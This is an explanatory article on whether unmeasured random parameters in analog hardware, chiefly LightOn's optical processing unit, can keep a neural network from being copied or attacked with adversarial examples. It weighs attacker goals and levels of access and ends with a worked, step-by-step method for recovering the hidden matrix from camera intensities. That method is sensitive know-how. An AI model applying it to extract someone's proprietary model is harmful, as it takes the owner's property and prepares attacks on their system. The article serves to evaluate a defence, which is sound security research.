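# Can hidden random parameters in analog hardware prevent neural network extraction?

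## What is hidden, what an attacker wants and what access the attacker has

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a trained neural network by someone who does not have its files. Training a good network takes expensive data and computing time, and an attacker with a copy gets the result for much less. The attacker can also study the copy in private to find inputs that make the original fail. Owners usually guard the files, watch for suspicious queries or make the answers less precise. Another defence is to run part of the network on an analog device whose numerical parameters nobody has ever measured, so there is no file of those parameters to steal.

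LightOn, a Paris company that built optical processors, proposed a defence based on hidden random parameters in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues, 2021). The defence sends a network's data through light scattered in a diffusive material. The researchers argued that the parameters of this step stay unknown even if an intruder controls the host computer, and that recovering them soon becomes impractical as the layer grows. Their experiments dealt with manipulated inputs, not with copying the network. Whether the same secrecy also prevents copying depends on what the attacker wants and what access the attacker has.

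### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a chain of simple steps, its layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers *a*, multiplies it by a matrix *A* of weights, adds a list *B* of biases and puts every resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function *g*:

f(a) = g(Aa + B)

A common choice for *g* is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and their values are set by training. The network processes labelled examples, and a loss function measures how far its answers are from the labels. An algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats.

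Backpropagation finds the gradient for an early layer by starting at the output and working backwards, multiplying at each layer by the transpose of the weight matrix (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped). This requires the actual numbers in every weight matrix it uses.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the input, working out how the loss changes with the pixels of an image rather than with the weights. Changing the pixels so that the loss goes up produces an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. For a natural input x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε. Under one common measure of distance, ε is the most that any single pixel may change. A standard attack, projected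 gradient descent, takes many small steps that raise the loss and brings the image back within ε of the original after each one.

That attack also needs to backpropagate through every layer. A layer with unknown parameters interrupts backpropagation, and LightOn's researchers call this defence parameter obfuscation.

### A layer computed by physics

Digital chips fetch weights from memory and multiply them by inputs, but a physical system can compute the weighted sum directly. In a crossbar, which is a grid of resistive devices, the conductances are the weights. When voltages are applied to one set of wires, each device passes a current equal to the voltage times its conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The crossbar therefore multiplies a vector by a matrix without any arithmetic circuit. In *Beyond Silicon*, a review of physical neural computing, Fischer, Ay and colleagues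 (2026) find the same principle in fluid networks, where hydraulic resistance serves as the weight, and in elastic structures, where stiffness does.

A crossbar imitates each operation of an ordinary layer. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with hardware that performs whatever transformation its physics produces. Designers sometimes leave such hardware untrained, treat it as a black box that scrambles the data in a useful way, and train only a simple layer that reads its output. LightOn's layer follows this pattern, with a fixed random physical step and trained digital layers around it.

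The company's device, the optical processing unit (OPU), uses a chip covered with tiny tilting mirrors to imprint a list of zeros and ones, x, on a laser beam. The beam then passes through a strongly scattering material, such as white paint containing titanium dioxide. Light from different mirrors takes many paths through the material and interferes, producing a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots, known as speckle, on a camera. The material mixes the light deterministically, although the pattern looks random. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) describes this mixing by a transmission matrix, U. For N mirrors and M camera pixels, U has M rows and N columns of complex numbers. Each number gives how strongly light from one mirror reaches one pixel and how much its wave is shifted (its phase).

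The camera registers only intensity, which is the squared magnitude of the light wave. The layer therefore computes

y = |Ux|²

or, for a single pixel m,

yₘ = |uₘ₁x₁ + uₘ₂x₂ + … + uₘₙxₙ|²

with n running up to N. The squaring acts as the layer's nonlinear function, and the camera rounds each result to 8 bits. According to Cappelli and colleagues, U can have up to a million rows and a million columns, and a matrix of that size would take about 8 terabytes to store. The OPU stores none of it. Saade, Caltagirone and colleagues (2015), in *Random Projections through multiple optical scattering*, had presented the optical method as a way to multiply by a very large random matrix without holding the matrix in memory. The secrecy came along with a design meant for speed and size.

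The distribution of U's entries is public. The entries behave like independent draws from a complex Gaussian distribution, in which the real and imaginary parts each follow a bell curve centred on zero. Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019) point out in *Don't take it lightly* that the values themselves are generally unknown and that many algorithms need only the distribution. Owner and attacker both start out without knowing the values, and the owner can train a network around an OPU and run it for years without learning any of them.

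Because the camera loses phase, intensities alone cannot determine U uniquely. Multiplying every entry in a row by the same complex number of magnitude one leaves the pixel's intensity unchanged for any input. So does flipping the sign of the imaginary part of every entry in a row, because x contains only real numbers. Recovering U therefore means finding any matrix that differs from it only in these two ways, since every such matrix reproduces the layer perfectly.

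### Three kinds of hidden parameter

Hidden layer parameters are the numbers that define an analog layer's operation but are not stored in any digital memory. (The term is unrelated to the usual "hidden layer", which means any layer between a network's input and output.) These parameters can be hidden for quite different reasons.

In scattering material, the entries of U are random and nobody has measured them. An attacker's first guess is a new random matrix from the same distribution, which shares only its statistics with U. The entries also contain no information about the task, because training did not change them.

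Fabrication produces random deviations from a known design. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran an image classifier on an IBM chip whose tiles hold 256 × 256 cells of phase-change memory, which can store weights as conductances. Analog conductances can't be written with perfect precision, so an attacker who knows the target weights still lacks the exact values on the chip. The targets are a close approximation, though, and only the difference is hidden. The owner often has reason to measure that difference, because Fischer and colleagues note that a digital model usually needs calibration to the individual device before a network trained on it will run accurately there. An owner who does this calibration is extracting the device's parameters and stores the result in a file. The IBM chip also has read noise, which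 can disturb an attack but changes with every use, so it has no fixed value to recover.

Programmed analog memory can also hold trained values that the owner deliberately conceals. These values were computed on a digital machine and stored in a file before being written into the chip, so their secrecy depends on what happened to that file as well as on how hard the chip is to read. An attacker would want these values most because they contain what the network learned.

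### What the attacker wants

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts attackers by motive. Some want the network itself because it is valuable property. Others want a copy for reconnaissance, to prepare a further attack, such as one using adversarial examples.

The most demanding goal would be a copy with identical weights. Jagielski and colleagues dismiss this as unattainable from inputs and outputs, which cannot single out the weights, just as intensities cannot single out U. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes no output. Jagielski and colleagues instead use functionally equivalent extraction, which requires the copy Ô to satisfy Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input x, where O is the victim. This is the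 sensible reading of exact extraction, since any remaining differences in the parameters don't affect the output.

Fidelity extraction is a less demanding goal, which requires the copy to agree with the victim, mistakes included, on inputs drawn from some chosen distribution. Task accuracy extraction requires only a functional copy, one that is right about as often as the victim, whatever its parameters are. Jagielski and colleagues rate task accuracy extraction the easiest of these goals. This matters commercially, because a thief who wants to sell image recognition has no use for the victim's mistakes and can settle for the easiest goal. An attacker doing reconnaissance does want the mistakes, because adversarial examples transfer better from a copy that makes the same ones.

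An attacker may only want adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. Finding them doesn't require a copy of the network. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing if a harmless program is classified as malicious.

### What the attacker can reach

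At the lowest level, query access, the attacker submits inputs to the whole network and sees its outputs. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish services by whether they return only the top label, the top label with a confidence score, scores for several or all labels, or the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the network computes its scores. An attacker who has stolen the digital weights has the files of all ordinary layers but no connection to the analog device. An attacker with device access can send chosen inputs straight to the analog layer and read its raw outputs. An attacker who physically possesses the device can also open it and attach instruments.

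The table sets the attacker's goals against these levels of access. Each cell states what the hidden layer would have to prevent.

| Access | Exact extraction | Functional copy | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Solving for the hidden and the digital parameters together from final outputs | Training another network on the victim's answers | Finding harmful changes by trial and error, or carrying them over from a copy |
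| Theft of digital weights | Inferring the hidden values from the trained layers around them | Putting a substitute in the gap and retraining the layers near it | Getting useful gradients from a surrogate, a digital stand-in for the analog layer |
| Device access | Computing the hidden values from chosen inputs and raw outputs | Fitting a surrogate to recorded inputs and outputs of the layer | Building good gradients from even a rough estimate of the hidden values |
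| Physical possession | Measuring what the normal outputs leave out, such as phase or internal currents | Running the stolen device itself | Unlimited trials on the real hardware |

Some of these cells look hard to defend whatever the layer is made of. A functional copy built from queries, for example, uses only answers that honest users also receive. Cappelli and colleagues observe that the owner of a network with a random layer can switch to a different random matrix and need only fine-tune the classifier, the last part of the network. A thief who has stolen the digital weights and has suitable training data could presumably do the same with their own random matrix. Hidden trained values would be harder for the thief to replace.

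LightOn's central claim depends on the distinction between stealing weights and having access to the device. A copied hard disk does not contain U's entries, so keeping U in physical form protects it from that kind of theft. But the host computer has to send x to the OPU and read y back, so an intruder who controls a running host can normally do both. Cappelli and colleagues say in the main text that U stays unknown if the host is compromised, and in an appendix that direct access to the host and OPU allows phase retrieval, the recovery of complex numbers from their magnitudes alone. Both statements can be true only if the recovery is too slow or too imprecise to be useful, so protection against such an intruder depends on how difficult the recovery is.

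An attacker who possesses the optical device can measure phase directly with an interferometer, an instrument that compares a light wave with a reference wave. Finding the matrix then becomes a linear problem. *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019) describes such set-ups as harder and more expensive to build and sensitive to their surroundings, which would slow a determined attacker but not stop one. Electronic hardware also leaks information. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a network's weights by monitoring the power consumption of the microprocessor that ran it.

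### What "white-box" means when one layer is unreadable

Researchers normally test a defence against a white-box attacker, whom Carlini and colleagues define as having complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses "gray-box" for everything in between.

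These labels become ambiguous when a layer can't be read. Cappelli and colleagues define white-box attacks as usual, as full access including parameters, but their white-box attacker lacks U and has to work around it, for instance by substituting another set of random weights. The optical layer in those experiments had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, so the attacker was missing about four million complex numbers. *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same company, started from the same position and then gave the attacker varying amounts of partial knowledge of U.

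Crossbar researchers distinguish attackers by their access to the analog hardware. *On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes earlier work with two attackers, one unaware of the analog hardware and one who ran the attack on the device itself, with the hardware in the loop. The network held up well against the unaware attacker, even when that attacker knew the digital weights, but lost much of that advantage once the attacker could use the hardware. Lammie and colleagues also give their strongest attacker full access to the chip, but that attacker still has to estimate the effective weights from measurements.

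So "white-box" may refer to an attacker who knows everything except the hidden values, one who can operate the device, or one who knows the hidden values too. Good results against the least informed of these attackers show that the network is robust as long as the hidden values stay secret, but are no evidence that the values will stay secret.

### A secret key and a secret design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed what became a long-standing rule in security engineering, that a system should withstand capture by the enemy. *Sitatapatra* (2019) restates it as the requirement that a system stay secure when everything about it except the value of a key is public. A defence that relies on a secret design fails this requirement. Such a design tends to leak as a whole and is hard to replace, whereas a key is a short piece of data that the owner can change quickly.

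LightOn published its code, the optical scheme and the distribution of U, and kept only the values of U secret, so its defence does not depend on a secret design. U therefore acts as a key. Carlini and colleagues accept that a white-box test may withhold a key from the attacker, provided that the key is easy to replace and that an adversary who queries the system cannot extract any information about it.

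U is fairly easy to replace. Cappelli and colleagues say that changing the wavelength of the light gives a new matrix, after which the classifier needs fine-tuning, and they suggest changing the matrix regularly so that nobody has time to recover it. Fabrication deviations are harder to replace, because the hardware must be reprogrammed or replaced. Replacing concealed trained values requires new training.

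The ban on extraction is harder to meet. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random vector added to a network's output, which an attacker can find by subtraction. U is much better protected, but it is also a fixed set of numbers in a known, simple formula, and its proponents concede that retrieval is possible. Earlier digital defences also used secret transformations. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), the classifier depends on a keyed transformation, while every other detail is public. A digital key must be stored in memory, where an intruder may find it. The scattering material removes that risk but lacks the mathematical hardness of a good cipher.

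*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) explains where that hardness comes from. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the outputs cannot work out the key, and it took their field decades to learn how. Nobody designs neural networks or scattering paint with this aim.

### Comparing the cost of attack with the cost of honest use

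If hidden parameters can be recovered in principle, the useful question is how much work it takes. Carlini and colleagues measure an extraction attack as cryptographers do, by the number of chosen inputs and the amount of computation it needs. Dividing the attacker's work by the work of one honest use gives a ratio, and how that ratio grows with the size of the layer is more informative than its value at any one size. For example, adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of searching all keys but hardly changes the honest user's work, so the defender can make the search infeasible with little extra effort.

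An honest user needs one camera exposure for each use of an OPU layer. Each exposure gives an attacker one number per row of U, and each row contains N unknown complex numbers, where N is the number of inputs to the layer. The attacker therefore needs a number of exposures at least proportional to N. Doubling N roughly doubles the exposures needed, a very modest increase in the attacker's work compared with what a cipher can impose.

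The number of operations in the recovery method that Gupta and colleagues describe in *Fast Optical System Identification* grows as MN log N. A digital computer would need about MN multiplications to push a single input through the same matrix. In their timings, recovery took about one minute with 1,024 inputs and about twelve minutes with 4,096. There were 32 times as many outputs as inputs in both cases, so the second matrix was 16 times larger. A published attack gives only an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs, since a better method may appear.

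The number of queries an attacker needs can grow more steeply. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks of width 3k that respond only in a tiny region of the input space, and finding that region takes on the order of pᵏ queries, where p is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so every three extra neurons multiply the number of queries by 256. These networks are artificial, though, and the result assumes that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

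Where the ratio grows only in proportion to N, a larger layer only delays the attacker, and the defender has to use the delay, for instance by replacing the matrix before the attacker finishes. The delay affects only attacks that need U. Someone who trains a functional copy on the network's answers uses about the same resources per query as an honest user, and the number of queries need not depend on the size of U.

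## Building and training a network around an unreadable optical layer

To defend a network with an OPU, its owner has to place the device between ordinary layers and train those layers without knowing U. Cappelli and colleagues first did this with VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. They called the defended network VGG-OPU and used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, public collections of small colour photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes.

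### One image through the network

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. The convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a texture, wherever it occurs. The last of these layers outputs 512 numbers, called features, that summarise the filters' responses.

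A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, turns the 512 features into another 512 numbers. In the standard VGG-16, a second fully connected layer of the same size follows, and a third computes the class scores. VGG-OPU replaces the second layer with the optical device.

The OPU accepts only zeros and ones, so the network first reduces each of the 512 numbers to its sign. The host computer sends these bits to the micromirror chip, where each bit controls whether light from its mirrors reaches the scattering material. The chip can have many more mirrors than the layer has inputs. The laboratory version that Saade and colleagues built had 1,920 × 1,080 mirrors, and each bit controlled a 16 × 9 block. The light from each block acts as a single input, and one column of U describes what happens to it.

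The light crosses the material and forms speckle on the camera, which returns 8,000 brightness values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. A final digital layer multiplies these values by its weights to get one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. From the features onwards, the whole calculation is

p = softmax(W₃ |U sign(W₁h)|²)

where h is the list of features, W₁ holds the weights before the OPU and W₃ the weights after it. The host stores W₁ and W₃ as ordinary files.

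A layer with random weights can still help a classifier. Multiplying out the square for pixel m gives

yₘ = Σᵢⱼ Re(uₘᵢ ūₘⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

where the bar means that the imaginary part changes sign and Re takes the real part. Each brightness value is therefore a random mixture of products of pairs of inputs. With 512 binary inputs there are about 131,000 distinct terms of this kind, and the final layer can respond to combinations of features that it could not detect if it received x directly. Saade and colleagues measured the benefit of random projections on handwritten digits. A linear classifier working on the raw pixels made 12% errors, and the same kind of classifier working on 10,000 simulated random projections made about 2%.

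### Why the entries behave like random draws

According to Saade and colleagues, a cube of white paint 100 micrometres on each side contains about ten million particles. Light travels only a few micrometres before changing direction, and on average takes tens of thousands of these steps before leaving the layer. Calculating U would require the exact position and shape of every particle.

Each entry of U is the sum of light contributions from an enormous number of paths between one input and one camera pixel. The paths differ in length, and with the green laser in that experiment, a difference of about a quarter of a micrometre is enough to flip a contribution's sign. The phases are therefore effectively random, and by the central limit theorem the sum of so many small contributions follows a bell curve. A different input or pixel involves a different set of paths, so its entry is nearly independent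 of the others.

The independence is only approximate. A bright spot in the speckle can cover several camera pixels, which then have similar values. Saade and colleagues reduced this effect by recording 400 × 400 pixels and averaging blocks of 4 × 4, which left 10,000 outputs. Their optical results matched a simulation with truly independent entries up to about 2,000 outputs but began to diverge beyond that. Adding noise to the simulation did not change its results, so they attributed the difference to remaining correlations between pixels. They expected to reduce these by matching the pixel size to the speckle or by changing the thickness of the material.

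As long as the material is stable, the same x produces the same speckle, apart from measurement noise. The final layer depends on this consistency because training fits W₃ to one particular U. The owner therefore can't back up the complete network by copying files, and must do at least some retraining if the device is damaged.

### What the camera discards

Green laser light oscillates more than 500 trillion times a second, far too fast for a camera to follow, so each pixel records only the total energy that arrives during the exposure. A field of 3 + 4i and a field of 5 both give a reading of 25, although their phases differ.

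Some information about phase still reaches the camera, because light from different mirrors interferes before it arrives. If only inputs 1 and 2 are on, the brightness at pixel m is

|uₘ₁ + uₘ₂|² = |uₘ₁|² + |uₘ₂|² + 2|uₘ₁||uₘ₂| cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the two entries. The reading depends on the difference between the phases but not on either phase alone. Someone who controls the inputs can therefore learn about phase from brightness measurements, even though no single measurement contains it.

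The camera rounds its readings, and Gupta and colleagues found that it also becomes unreliable below a certain brightness. Cappelli and colleagues left the rounding out of their simulations because it had little influence on the network's results.

### Training without the matrix

Backpropagation would have to carry the loss from the camera's output back to the bits on the mirrors. For that it needs the rate at which each brightness value changes with each input, which is

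∂yₘ/∂xₙ = 2 Re(ūₘₙzₘ), with zₘ = uₘ₁x₁ + … + uₘₙxₙ summed over all N inputs

This expression contains the unknown entry uₘₙ and the complex field zₘ, whose phase the camera discards. The binary step would also stop backpropagation, even if the owner knew U, because its output is constant except where it jumps from zero to one, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Cappelli and colleagues skip both obstacles with direct feedback alignment (DFA), a training method that sends the error at the output straight to an earlier layer through a fixed random matrix. The two rules for changing W₁ differ in one term:

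| Backpropagation in the standard VGG-16 | DFA in VGG-OPU |
|---|---|
| ΔW₁ = −[(W₂ᵀd) ⊙ g′(s)] hᵀ | ΔW₁ = −[(Fe) ⊙ g′(s)] hᵀ |

Here s = W₁h is the list of the layer's weighted sums, g′(s) is the slope of the nonlinear function applied to them, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The formulas leave out biases and the size of the training step. In the left-hand rule, W₂ is the weight matrix of the next layer and d is the rate at which the loss changes with that layer's weighted sums. In the right-hand rule, e is the error at the output and F is the fixed random matrix. The backward pass skips both the optics and the binary step, so the binary step's zero slope does not enter the calculation.

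For the usual loss functions, e is the network's answer minus the correct one. If the network gives a picture of a dog a probability of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", the entry of e for "dog" is −0.7 and the entry for "cat" is 0.6. With ten classes and 512 outputs in the layer before the OPU, F has 512 rows and 10 columns. It turns the ten errors into 512 signals, one for each output. F is an ordinary digital matrix that does not depend on U, so the owner can store it and an intruder can copy it.

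At the start of training, the random signal Fe has no relation to the true gradient. It becomes useful through alignment, in which the network's forward weights change until Fe approximates the signal backpropagation would send. The approximation can be rough, because a small step still lowers the loss if it points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent.

The final layer needs no such workaround because its ordinary gradient uses only the error e and the camera's readings y, which the host has. The update is ΔW₃ = −eyᵀ. DFA trains convolutional layers poorly, so Cappelli and colleagues put a fully connected layer directly before the OPU, apply DFA there, and use backpropagation to train the convolutional layers that precede it.

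| Part of the network | VGG-OPU | ROPUST |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | Backpropagation, starting from the DFA signal | No further training |
| Fully connected layer before the OPU (W₁) | DFA | DFA |
| Binary step and OPU | No training | No training |
| Final layer (W₃) | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |

An attacker who needs gradients for adversarial examples can try the same shortcut, but Cappelli and colleagues found that it produces much weaker attacks than full backpropagation does on an ordinary network.

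### Accuracy of the first design

A defence is of little use if it makes the network much less accurate. Cappelli and colleagues report that VGG-OPU was no less accurate than VGG-16 on unaltered images in the tests where an attacker calculates gradients. Elsewhere in the paper they call the decrease in accuracy "minimal", which is a slightly weaker claim.

They also tested transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on one network against another. For these tests they trained a standard VGG-16 with the hybrid of DFA and backpropagation, then put the OPU behind its convolutional layers and fine-tuned only the classifier. They made two versions for each dataset and report that these classified about 85% and 80% of unaltered images correctly on CIFAR-10, and about 72% and 68% on CIFAR-100. On both datasets the less accurate version was more robust, so an owner can give up some accuracy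 for extra protection.

The researchers trained the undefended network in this comparison to match the accuracy of the better VGG-OPU. This makes the comparison of robustness fair, but it can't show how much the optical layer reduces accuracy. The evidence that the layer doesn't reduce accuracy comes from the other tests, which used one architecture and two datasets of small images.

### Adding the layer to networks that are already robust

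By July 2021 the company's researchers accepted that parameter obfuscation alone protects less well than adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but other groups had already published many networks trained to resist attacks, and Cappelli and colleagues designed ROPUST to be added to these networks. They took nine models from RobustBench, a public benchmark and collection of robust networks, kept the convolutional layers unchanged, and replaced the classifier with a fully connected layer, a binary step, an OPU and a final layer.

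The optical layer had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. Training the new classifier took 10 epochs (complete passes through the training images) and as little as 10 minutes on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor. It used only unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The convolutional layers were already robust, so the computationally demanding part of the work didn't have to be repeated.

Accuracy on unaltered images typically stayed the same, and for some models it improved. Only one model, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, became less accurate with the new classifier. Adding the optical layer to a network that someone else has already made robust therefore seems to cause little loss of accuracy and take little training time, at least on CIFAR-10.

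Training does, however, expose the layer to the host. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten epochs pass about half a million binary inputs and their outputs through the host. An intruder present during training could record all these pairs without sending the device any unusual inputs. These are not the inputs an attacker would choose, but they far outnumber the 512 unknowns in each row of U.

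### Real and simulated layers

Some of the published results come from a physical OPU and others from a computer simulation with a random matrix in memory.

| Tests | Inputs | Outputs | Entries in U | Optical layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-OPU, white-box attacks | 512 | 8,000 | 4.1 million | Real |
| VGG-OPU, transfer attacks | 1,024 | 8,000 | 8.2 million | Real |
| VGG-OPU, black-box attacks | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20 million | Simulated |
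| ROPUST, main tests | 512 | 8,000 | 4.1 million | Real |

The researchers simulated the layer in the black-box tests for convenience, since those attacks can require up to 15,000 queries per image. They also simulated it when they removed parts of ROPUST one at a time to see which mattered. Some of those variants could not run on the device, because its mirrors require binary inputs and its camera always squares the field. They used simulation again to test attackers with partial knowledge of U, because they needed the true matrix to reveal a controlled amount of it.

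Cappelli and colleagues give two reasons in the ROPUST paper for using the optics even if a simulation works as well. A graphics processor cannot guarantee that U stays secret, and storing U takes a lot of memory when the layer is large.

The memory argument doesn't apply at the sizes tested. A matrix with 4.1 million complex entries takes about 33 megabytes at 8 bytes per entry, which any modern graphics processor can hold. The argument does apply to layers near the device's limits, where the same storage format requires terabytes. At 512 inputs, secrecy is the only remaining reason to use a physical layer for this defence.

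### Later networks and the availability of the device

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) used the OPU on a much larger scale but for a different purpose in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures with direct feedback*. Their OPU calculates the DFA signal itself, using light to multiply the error by a random matrix that takes the place of F. The network's forward calculation stays digital. The finished network therefore has no layer whose parameters are hidden, and someone who copies its weights has all of it and doesn't need the OPU.

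Their largest language model, trained on film dialogue, was a Transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. It had 1.07 billion parameters, of which 330 million received the optical signal directly. It learned somewhat more slowly than with digital DFA, and training took about 20 hours, compared with about 2 hours for backpropagation in the same configuration. They limited its context to 24 tokens (words or parts of words) to keep the number of optical operations manageable. The text it produced lacked logical connections between lines.

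A task with larger inputs suited the device better. The researchers trained a Transformer with 134 million parameters to predict surface temperatures from 55,296 input values, and it performed about as well as one trained by backpropagation. For a fully connected network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, optical training took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39.

These experiments are also relevant to the secrecy of the forward layer. DFA needs the product of the matrix and the error, but the camera measures only the product's squared magnitude. Wang and colleagues recover the product from these intensity measurements by encoding the inputs suitably, without an interferometer. OPU users therefore already overcome the camera's loss of phase in normal operation.

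Other optical designs may be harder to describe with a single matrix. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* describes a cavity in which repeated scattering makes the random projection nonlinear before the light reaches a detector. The cavity compresses the data strongly but keeps enough information for a digital decoder to perform various tasks. The formula y = |Ux|² would not describe such a layer, so an attacker would need a different model.

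In 2021, researchers could use an OPU through LightOn's cloud service. *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (2021) presented it as the first photonic AI accelerator on the market for large-scale work. That December, LightOn's team announced in Nuit Blanche's *LightOn Photonic coprocessor integrated into European AI Supercomputer* (2021) that an OPU had been installed in one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers as part of a pilot programme.

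The company was already moving away from hardware. LightOn's *Document d'enregistrement* (2024), filed before its stock-market listing, dates the decision to specialise in generative AI to 2020 and describes a business that sells two software products. In *Photonic computing for large-scale AI applications*, co-founder Daudet (2025) dates the change to 2021. His slides from December 2025 list the hardware as internal research and give its current stage as "Back to the lab". On its website, LightOn says that it "developed" the OPU and still links to the software library for it, but does not offer to sell or rent one.

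Anyone who wants to use or independently test the defence now would probably have to build the optical layer. The OPU used off-the-shelf components, and the laboratory version consisted of a laser, a micromirror chip, lenses, a polariser, a camera and a thin layer of white paint on a microscope slide.

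## Recovering the hidden matrix from light intensities

An attacker with device access can recover each row of U separately, because each camera pixel depends on a single row. One exposure gives a reading for every pixel, so the same inputs work for all rows. It is therefore enough to explain how to recover one row, u = (u₁, …, u_N).

In *Don't take it lightly*, Gupta and colleagues worked out the main idea and recovered the phases that the camera discards, but did not calculate U. They later recovered U in *Fast Optical System Identification*. They wanted the phases because many algorithms that use random projections need them, and neither paper is about security. LightOn's co-founder Laurent Daudet was a co-author, and the team ran its experiments on one of the company's OPUs. A recovery method for the device was therefore public before LightOn proposed the defence.

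### Treating camera readings as distances

For an input x, the field at the pixel, z = u₁x₁ + … + u_Nx_N, is a point in the complex plane. The camera measures |z|², the squared distance from this point to the origin. The reading therefore determines which circle around the origin the point lies on, but not where on that circle it is.

A second input, x′, has its own field, z′. Because scattering is linear, the input x − x′ produces the field z − z′, and the camera reads

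|z − z′|²

This is the squared distance between the two points. An attacker who controls the inputs can therefore measure how far apart two points are without seeing either of them. Gupta and colleagues call the technique numerical interferometry, because the reading comes from interference between two inputs.

A layer with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that one row of its matrix is u = (1 + 2i, 1 − 2i, −2 + 2i). The attacker doesn't know these values and displays six patterns:

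| Pattern | Role | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Anchor A | 4 |
| 111 | Anchor B | 4 |
| 001 | B minus A | 8 |
| 100 | Probe | 5 |
| 010 | A minus probe | 5 |
| 011 | B minus probe | 1 |

### Locating the anchors

Anchors are reference inputs whose points the attacker locates before any others. The dark input, 000, is also an anchor, and its point is at the origin because its field is zero.

If r and s are the points of two anchors, the law of cosines gives

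Re(r̄s) = ½(|r|² + |s|² − |r − s|²)

The right-hand side contains only camera readings. The left-hand side is the inner product of the two points, which depends on their distances from the origin and the angle between them. For A and B it is ½(4 + 4 − 8) = 0, so the lines from the origin to A and B are perpendicular. Each point is √4 = 2 away from the origin. If the attacker puts A at 2 on the horizontal axis, B can be at either 2i or −2i. The attacker can pick 2i.

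Multidimensional scaling does the same for any number of anchors. The attacker puts all the inner products in a matrix G and finds its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, and the corresponding eigenvectors, v₁, v₂ and so on. For points in a plane, only the first two eigenvalues can differ from zero, and anchor number s is at

√λ₁ v₁(s) + i√λ₂ v₂(s)

where v₁(s) is entry s of v₁. Measurement errors make the other eigenvalues slightly different from zero, and the attacker ignores them.

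The calculation tolerates rough data. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) applied it to train times between five Swiss cities and obtained a recognisable map, although trains run at different speeds and railway lines bend around lakes and mountains.

### Locating every other point

Once the anchors are in place, the attacker can find any other point from its distances to them. Let the unknown point be z = a + bi and let an anchor be at r = p + qi. Expanding the squared distance and moving |r|² to the left gives

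|z − r|² − |r|² = −2pa − 2qb + (a² + b²)

The left-hand side is known, but the right-hand side contains the squares of the unknowns a and b, which would normally make the equation harder to solve. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by treating a² + b² as a third unknown, c, so that every anchor gives a linear equation in a, b and c.

In the example, the probe's squared distances to the anchors at 0, 2 and 2i are 5, 5 and 1. The three equations are

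5 = c

5 − 4 = −4a + c

1 − 4 = −4b + c

The solution is c = 5, a = 1 and b = 2, so the probe's field is 1 + 2i. As a check, a² + b² = 5.

Three anchors are enough as long as they do not lie on one line. If the anchors were at 0, 2 and 4, the unknown b would disappear from all three equations, and the attacker could not tell 1 + 2i from its mirror image, 1 − 2i.

If the last reading were inaccurate, say 1.4 instead of 1, b would come out as 1.9 instead of 2. An anchor further from the origin would reduce this error, because the attacker would divide by a larger number. With more than three anchors there are more equations than unknowns, so a least-squares fit averages out some of the error.

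In *Don't take it lightly*, Gupta and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to locate each new point together with all the anchors. Each run could rotate or reflect the whole set of points, so they then had to realign it until the anchors matched their earlier positions. The later method locates the anchors once and keeps them fixed. For a given row, every probe then gives the same small set of equations except for the readings on the left-hand side, so the computer can solve for all the probes together.

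### From fields to matrix entries

After this step the missing phases are no longer a problem. The attacker knows both the inputs and the complex fields they produce, and each field is a plain weighted sum of the unknown entries. In the example,

u₁ = 1 + 2i (from pattern 100)

u₁ + u₂ = 2 (from pattern 110)

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 2i (from pattern 111)

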